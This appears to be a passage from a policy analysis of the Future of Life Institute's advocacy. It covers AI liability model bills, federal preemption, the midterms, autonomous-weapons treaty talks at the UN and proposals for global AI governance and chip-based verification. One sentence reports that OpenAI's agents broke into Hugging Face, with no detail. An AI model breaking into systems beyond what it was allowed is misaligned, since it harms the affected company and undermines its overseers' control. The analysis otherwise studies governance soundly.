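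On 16 September FLI and 19 other organisations wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the leaders of the two parties in the Senate. The letter, as published by ARI (2026), asks that any federal framework:

- put the government in charge of safety standards for advanced AI and make them binding and enforceable, so that companies don't write their own rules;
- require substantive, transparent and independent evaluations of advanced models and their development, with mandatory audits;
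- set a strong floor and preserve the states' right to add regulations beyond it.

The signatories called these demands a minimum. They said whistleblower protections and rules on children's chatbots also deserve attention, but did not demand them. The Senate bill, as Reuters described it, could have met their first demand while violating the last. The letter is firmer on state powers than Kleinman's two statements, which left room for a strong enough federal law to replace state rules.

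Congress had not settled the matter by December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections and say a federal standard is possible. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Bills the outgoing Congress hasn't passed will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

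There is little public record of the role Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, played in these events. His former employer, Thune, took part in the Senate talks and received the letter, but the letter doesn't mention Van Beek. The spending totals in FLI's federal lobbying filings don't show which senators he met or what he asked of them.

### Who would pay for harm

FLI also wants new state laws, and on 24 July 2026 it published three model liability bills for state legislatures to adopt. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company is liable even if it was careful, so a firm that uses explosives must pay for a neighbour's broken wall however carefully it set the charge.

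*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) applies strict liability to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Tsalidis argues that training and releasing such models resembles other activities the law treats as abnormally dangerous, in that the possible harm is grave, reasonable care can't remove the risk, and a few companies make the profit.

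For smaller harms, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would have courts treat a model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The victim would have to prove a defect, and the court would consider the developer's testing, its safeguards and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model. If the developer failed to keep records, the court could assume they would have hurt its case. Victims need these records because they have no other way to learn what the developer knew.

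The third bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), covers chatbots that children might use. An evaluator chosen by the state would have to certify each chatbot before its release. The developer and the operator (the company that offers the chatbot) would have to pay for any actual injury it caused a user of any age, even if they took all reasonable care and no safer design existed.

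| Model bill | Who pays | For what | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Frontier developers that helped build the model | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or over $1bn of property damage within a year, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | That the model caused it |
| Product liability | Developers, distributors and deployers | Harm of any size | A defect that caused the harm |
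| Child safety | The chatbot's developer and operator | Any actual injury to a user | That using the chatbot caused it |

Suppose a start-up builds a homework tutor on a large developer's model and fine-tunes it to sound friendlier. A 15-year-old tells the tutor she is thinking of hurting herself, and it encourages her. She survives, with medical bills of $300,000. Both companies had followed normal industry practice.

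Her family would get nothing under the catastrophic-harm bill, because one injury is far below the threshold. Under the product bill, they would have to show that the model was defective, perhaps because its safeguards failed in long conversations. The developer couldn't blame the start-up's changes, since the bill doesn't accept routine fine-tuning as an excuse. Liability would be joint and several, so the family could collect the full $300,000 from the developer. If the court held the start-up one-third responsible, the developer could recover $100,000 from the start-up.

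The child-safety bill would be the easiest for the family to use, because they would not have to argue over whether the tutor was defective. They would still have to prove that the tutor caused the injury, and both companies would reply that she was already in distress. Strict liability doesn't remove the need to prove causation, which may be the main dispute in cases about suicide or self-harm.

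The catastrophic-harm bill could still apply if the developer had enough customers, because it adds up serious physical injuries from all of one developer's models over twelve months. If 499 other people were injured in that period, the total would reach 500 and the developer would be strictly liable, even though the injuries were separate. The start-up would be exempt. FLI presents the bill as a response to bioweapons and crippled infrastructure, but it could apply much more widely, since a developer with hundreds of millions of users might reach 500 injuries without any single disaster.

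In a real disaster, the difficulty for victims would be collecting the money. If a developer caused $50 billion of damage and had $10 billion, they would recover 20 cents on the dollar. Tsalidis's bill lets them pursue other frontier developers only if those developers also worked on the model, and it doesn't require anyone to carry insurance. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes that all frontier companies jointly cover whatever one of them can't pay, as American insurers cover a failed competitor's claims through state guaranty associations. Careful companies would then pay for damage caused by careless ones, but this would give them a reason to monitor their competitors.

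Opponents of the child-safety approach prefer to start with parents. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a technology think tank, argues that families differ and that good parental controls suit them better than bans or sweeping restrictions on age and content. FLI's bill doesn't ban children from using chatbots, so part of this criticism doesn't apply to it. But state certification is a uniform rule, and the bill requires a new evaluation after any substantive change to a chatbot, which would be slow and expensive for a developer that updates its product every few weeks. Parental controls, though, would have done little for the girl in the example if her parents thought she was doing her homework.

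All three bills also state that an AI model is not a legal person and that a company can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes legal personhood for AI as a practical tool, because some actions of autonomous systems can't be satisfactorily attributed to any developer, operator or user. This leaves a gap if the law requires someone to be at fault. Strict liability closes it by making the developer pay regardless of fault, and the developer, unlike a model, has money to pay with. The public largely agrees with FLI on this. FLI's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters wanted AI always treated as a tool and 11 per cent favoured eventual legal rights or personhood for advanced systems.

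A federal ceiling could block these bills. The draft Great American AI Act would have exempted general product-liability law, but the catastrophic-harm bill applies only to frontier AI and names "development, training, and release" as the dangerous activity. Developers would have a good argument that the bill regulates development.

### AI convergence

Hamza Chaudhry works on risks of harm that lawsuits can't repair. When the Biden administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024, he welcomed its plans to build government expertise and evaluate models. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), he also warned against a purely competitive approach and called for working with strategic competitors as well as allies. FLI's answer to the argument about China is that getting ahead of rivals isn't enough, because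 America's security depends partly on what they do with AI.

Chaudhry's largest public project since then is a series of workshops with the Federation of American Scientists. More than 300 people attended sessions on biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks. The workshops led to the Federation's report *Converging Risks* (2026), which FLI paid for and which thanks Chaudhry by name. The Federation's authors are responsible for its views.

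FLI treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat means the people or systems that could do harm, vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them, and consequence means the damage. AI may increase all three at once, and because they are multiplied together, moderate increases in each can greatly increase the risk. If AI made each of them 50 per cent worse, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high. Nobody can measure these quantities so precisely, but the formula explains why FLI talks about convergence instead of treating AI as one more item on a list of dangers. A false warning of a nuclear attack, for instance, becomes more dangerous if AI has also shortened the time leaders have to question it.

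The authors recommend that governments:

- hire technical experts and learn to check claims about AI without relying on the companies;
- improve the testing of models and watch for early signs of dangerous abilities;
- secure models, control access to them and require companies to report incidents;
- require independent review, audit logs and meaningful human control for high-risk uses, including systems close to nuclear weapons;
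- delay broad access to abilities that favour attackers, and strengthen defensive uses of AI;
- prepare for failures, for example with public health plans.

Most of these measures were chosen because they make sense even to people who doubt that AI will escape human control. The paper describes three views of AI, as overhyped, as a powerful but normal technology, and as a possible autonomous power, and relies mainly on the last two. People who think AI is overhyped therefore had less influence on the conclusions than people who share FLI's concerns.

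### The coalition and the midterms

FLI's allies in the September letter ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. It had been gathering such partners for some time. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, lists more than 40 organisations as endorsers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI. At least six of the endorsers, besides FLI, later signed the September letter.

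The Declaration opposes legal personhood for AI and the use of AI to avoid liability, and Tsalidis turned both positions into model bills four months later. It also calls on developers not to design systems that would deserve personhood. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a post on an online forum, interprets this as a call not to build sentient AI at all. Teachers and actors worried about their jobs probably didn't support the Declaration for that reason, but a broad text lets groups support it for different reasons.

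FLI has also run a public advertising campaign, Protect What's Human. FLI's accounts report only total spending on media and outreach, not the campaign's cost.

After the November 2026 midterm elections, Kleinman (2026) declared in *Statement* that the "pro-human movement is winning". He wrote that voters in Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money, but he named no candidates or races.

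The spending figures support part of this. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two networks of political committees with AI money spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores of New York, who later signed the September letter. The networks then pulled back, and by late October only 5 per cent of the industry committees' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

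But that retreat also means few voters in close races had the chance to rebuke a candidate for taking the committees' money. The money came from both sides of the debate over regulation. OpenAI's president helped to fund one network, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the other, which supports tighter rules. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith also point out that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Kleinman has good evidence that AI companies are unpopular, but little that AI decided who won.

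## Autonomous weapons and AI agreements at the UN

FLI was campaigning against autonomous weapons years before it hired anyone in Brussels. Its open letter from AI and robotics researchers has 34,378 signatories, according to FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and a 2018 pledge never to let a machine decide to take a human life has 5,218. The policy team now wants a treaty or protocol that legally binds the states that join it.

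### Which weapons are autonomous

The computer scientist Russell (2022) defines autonomous weapons as weapons that, once activated, can attack people and objects without further human intervention. Their software searches data from cameras, radar or heat sensors for anything that fits a description of the target. When it finds a match, the weapon fires without a person's approval (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

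A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous in this sense, because its pilot decides when to fire. Software that only suggests targets isn't either, because a person has to approve them. Missile defences are harder to classify. Some fit Russell's definition because they fire without human approval, since an incoming missile leaves little time to get it. *FLI’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones 2020) left them out because they target missiles, not people.

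Suppose a pilot steers a drone towards a military truck and marks it on a screen. Jamming then cuts the radio link, and the drone follows the truck by itself and hits it. A person selected the target, so the drone worked like an ordinary guided missile. But suppose the truck drives under a bridge and two identical trucks come out. If the software picks one, it has selected a target, and the drone is an autonomous weapon for its last few seconds. An inspector can't tell from the outside whether a drone is an autonomous weapon, because that depends on its software and on what happens in flight. Ukrainian start-ups were already building drones that track and attack targets autonomously in 2024, according to a New York Times report cited in the Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat’s Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024).

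When software suggests targets, a person can be formally in charge without exercising much judgement. An officer who approves a hundred targets in half an hour has 18 seconds for each. FLI argues in Tech Policy Press that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, is leading militaries to yield control. A treaty limited to weapons that fire by themselves would not cover such software. Governments have begun to discuss the problem elsewhere. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes growing attention since 2023 to military AI in general.

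### What FLI would ban and what it would regulate

FLI wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, are highly unpredictable or operate beyond meaningful human control. It would let armies keep other autonomous weapons under rules, such as limits on where and for how long they operate. The drone in the example targets a vehicle, so FLI would probably want it regulated rather than banned, even though it would also kill the driver.

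In 2020 FLI's stated goal was an outright ban, but Jones's definition had already excluded weapons with non-human targets. FLI now wants limits on those weapons too.

Jones acknowledged that nobody has settled what "meaningful" control is. The British government has argued that a definition of autonomous weapons would be "a gift to our adversaries", according to Computer Weekly, while other states want to agree on one before negotiating anything. FLI replies in its guide that negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty left their definition until the end. That is a fair answer to states that want a treaty but disagree about its scope, but it won't persuade a government that suspects the definition will cover weapons it already has.

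### The case for a treaty and the replies

FLI argues on moral grounds that only a person should decide to kill. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology can't fix the moral problem of letting machines make that decision. Jones added that if people give up the decision to kill, it will be hard to insist on human responsibility when courts or hospitals use AI.

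The United States has replied that autonomous weapons might hit their targets more precisely than people do, NDTV reported from the 2021 talks. If so, some civilians would die because of a ban, and the moral argument for it would have to justify those deaths. FLI accepts that the weapons may eventually comply better with the laws of war, but answers that weapons able to tell people apart are also better tools for genocide or assassination. That is a good reason to fear their misuse, but it doesn't show that a law-abiding army should go without them.

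The second argument is about accountability. If a weapon mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the commander can say it had passed its tests, and the manufacturer can say the commander used it in the wrong place. FLI warns that judges may not know whom to hold responsible. The United States and Israel consider existing law sufficient, and that law already makes the commander answerable for an attack. Hinds agrees that the commander remains accountable. The remaining dispute is over how much a commander must be able to predict and control before launching a weapon. Jones, citing the Red Cross, called this a notable gap in the law.

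Existing law is a weaker answer to FLI's argument about escalation, because the laws of war regulate how armies fight and do little to stop a war from starting by accident. Each side trains its weapons on secret data, so neither can test how its weapons will react to the other's. If one side's drones make an unexpected move, the other's may respond within seconds, before anyone can intervene. FLI calls this a "flash war" and cites war games by the American think tank RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

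FLI also fears the spread of cheap copies of autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir, who leads its work on military AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones. Criminals don't sign treaties, so a ban would affect them only if it reduced the number of weapons and components that states and companies make and sell. FLI argues in its guide that a treaty can still limit the spread of the weapons within a region. It adds that the United States, Russia and China restricted their use or production of landmines without ratifying the treaty that bans them. Those restrictions are voluntary, however, and a government can drop them when it goes to war.

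India has different objections. It considers a treaty premature and says it doesn't want to widen the technology gap between states.

### Consensus in Geneva and votes in New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal. The main result of the first ten years was a list of eleven guiding principles, adopted in 2019. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, attributes the great powers' reluctance to their rivalry and their wish to keep a military advantage.

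The UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states and can decide by majority. It can also discuss human rights and the spread of weapons to armed groups, whereas the CCW has kept to the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that a handful of opponents would find it much harder to stop progress in the Assembly. In November 2023 an Assembly committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Russia and India both voted against it, and either could have blocked it at the CCW in Geneva.

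That resolution only asked for governments' views, though, and a treaty negotiated through the Assembly would bind only the states that joined. Jones wanted a ban to include a critical mass of the countries leading AI development, but a treaty that Russia and the United States had tried to prevent probably wouldn't achieve that. FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre still told Computer Weekly that the Assembly should negotiate one, and said members could continue to develop defences against autonomous weapons. FLI is counting on a widely supported ban to eventually restrain countries outside it.

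### FLI's diplomacy

In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference on autonomous weapons, where Max Tegmark, FLI's president, made a statement. The 33 Latin American and Caribbean states taking part issued the Belén Communiqué, which calls for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. The Future of Life Institute (2023) welcomed the conference as a way of gradually sidelining the CCW talks in Geneva. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, credits the communiqué with making work outside the CCW normal and involving Caribbean states that don't belong to the CCW, but notes that the communiqué set no roadmap. Tegmark's speech is weak evidence that FLI influenced the text, since he was a guest at a meeting Costa Rica convened.

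That same month, Brakel and Hehir hosted a panel with Russell at a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. FLI also runs a monthly newsletter and a database of autonomous weapons on the market. Its guide for diplomats new to the subject contains a timeline, replies to common objections and a list of states' positions.

FLI counted 119 states in favour of a binding instrument in 2024, 10 against and 59 undeclared. The count of supporters was generous, since it included China, which supported negotiations only "if and when conditions are ripe", and Turkey, which diplomats listed among the opponents two years later.

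In September 2026 FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Ministers and UN officials at the forum urged states to begin treaty negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). Few advocacy groups share a platform with six governments, so the forum is good evidence of access. It is weaker evidence of influence, because the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had been asking for a treaty since 2023.

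News reports from the November conference quote Tegmark and Hehir but not Ann Deer, who leads FLI's engagement with the UN. Private talks with delegations leave little public record, so it is hard to tell what difference she made.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The text that reached the Review Conference was already weaker than most states wanted. In September an expert group had adopted a report that could serve as a basis for a treaty. Russia and the United States insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The final version dropped references to ethics, the design and development of weapons, and whether their behaviour is predictable and explainable. Human Rights Watch still thought the text was enough to begin negotiations.

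Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed doing so. The conference opened on 16 November, and by the middle of the week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia had objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States had proposed spending five more years on optional guidelines. Russia also kept out observers, including the EU, so the talks continued informally.

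Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, followed the changes to the draft. The table is based on his account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
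| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

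Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The negotiators announced the deal an hour after the last change. States will try to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but haven't committed to binding rules, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's own proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. That mandate specified a convention, but the CCW's new mandate doesn't say whether the instrument will be binding. States could therefore fulfil it in 2028 with a non-binding document, and any one of them can block even that.

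Russia was the most stubborn opponent of binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Some of the treaty's strongest supporters made concessions in the final hours because they feared ending with no agreement. The United States is unlikely to soften its position soon, since President Trump's 2025 security strategy promises that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

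Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could view it pessimistically. Tegmark told the Associated Press that states had settled for just talking about the issue "for the 14th year". The Future of Life Institute's official reaction, in the headline of its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), was "We must take the issue elsewhere". "Slaughterbots" is the institute's name for autonomous weapons that kill people.

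Moving the talks elsewhere may now be harder. FLI's guide had warned that opponents use each new CCW mandate as a reason to keep talking there, and they now have one that lasts until 2028. Supporters who accepted the deal will have to explain why they don't want to wait for its result. States also have options short of a treaty. Jones suggested national laws and political declarations. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard wants states to be more open about their positions so that they can coordinate better.

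### A global agreement on AI

Jones described autonomous weapons as an early test of whether states can govern AI together. If they couldn't avoid an arms race in these weapons, Jones found it "nearly impossible" to see how they would avoid a reckless race to build AI as capable as people. By that standard, November's result is discouraging. The comparison may be too gloomy, though, because a small workshop can assemble a drone, while only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models. An AI agreement would have fewer parties to monitor, but it would depend heavily on the United States and China.

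The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it wants a new international agency for AI and a global agreement that would spread AI's benefits and limit its risks.

Both ideas received unusual attention in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies and their executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous kinds of development, and exclude companies that don't comply. Any government could begin most of these measures without waiting for a treaty.

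Four days later Brakel responded to a joint appeal by heads of state for an international institution to govern AI. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had also proposed on-site inspectors. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called these proposals excellent first steps and made three further demands.

The most urgent proposal was that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until research has made it safe. Brakel credited the idea to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. The proposal needs a clearer boundary, because an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training software and a company that has thousands of agents design its next model are both using AI to build better AI. Brakel presumably means the second but doesn't say where the limit should be. Aguirre had asked for a complete halt.

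Brakel also insisted that governments must not give AI companies a liability shield, a law that protects them from lawsuits. Inspectors can miss dangers, and a company that victims could not sue would have less reason to look for them itself.

The third demand was for investment in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China. Training an advanced model takes so many specialised chips that it is difficult to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in FLI's catastrophic-harm bill, would take 100,000 chips about 29 days if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. Inspectors could count the chips, and devices built into the chips might report how much computation they had done without revealing the model.

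This would work better for a limit on the size of training runs than for a limit on self-improvement. Agents that write code and run many small experiments use the same chips as agents that do a customer's accounts, so a meter that only measures computation couldn't distinguish between them. A device that recorded more detail could, but it might also expose trade secrets or military work. Kritski and Almeida (2026) point out that AI's abilities are hard to measure, change quickly and matter to both economic and military power. American and Chinese officials did resume talks on AI in May 2026.

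Uppsala University (2026) raised a more general doubt, arguing that verification has worked when rivals trusted each other somewhat and both felt vulnerable, and that this period has ended. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Brakel's proposal partly answers this doubt, since a reliable device would reduce the trust each side needs. But both sides would still have to trust the device, and China might suspect that American-designed monitoring hardware was being used to spy on it.

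Autonomous weapons would be even harder to check, because a software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one after the inspectors had left. Jones argued that a treaty can do good without enforcement, citing the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined that treaty but secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme.

An international AI agency would also need a way to act on violations. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Aguirre's proposal to shut companies out of markets avoids the veto, and the European Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model. The threat of losing market access works on a company that wants European customers, but not on a government that develops AI in secret for its own use.
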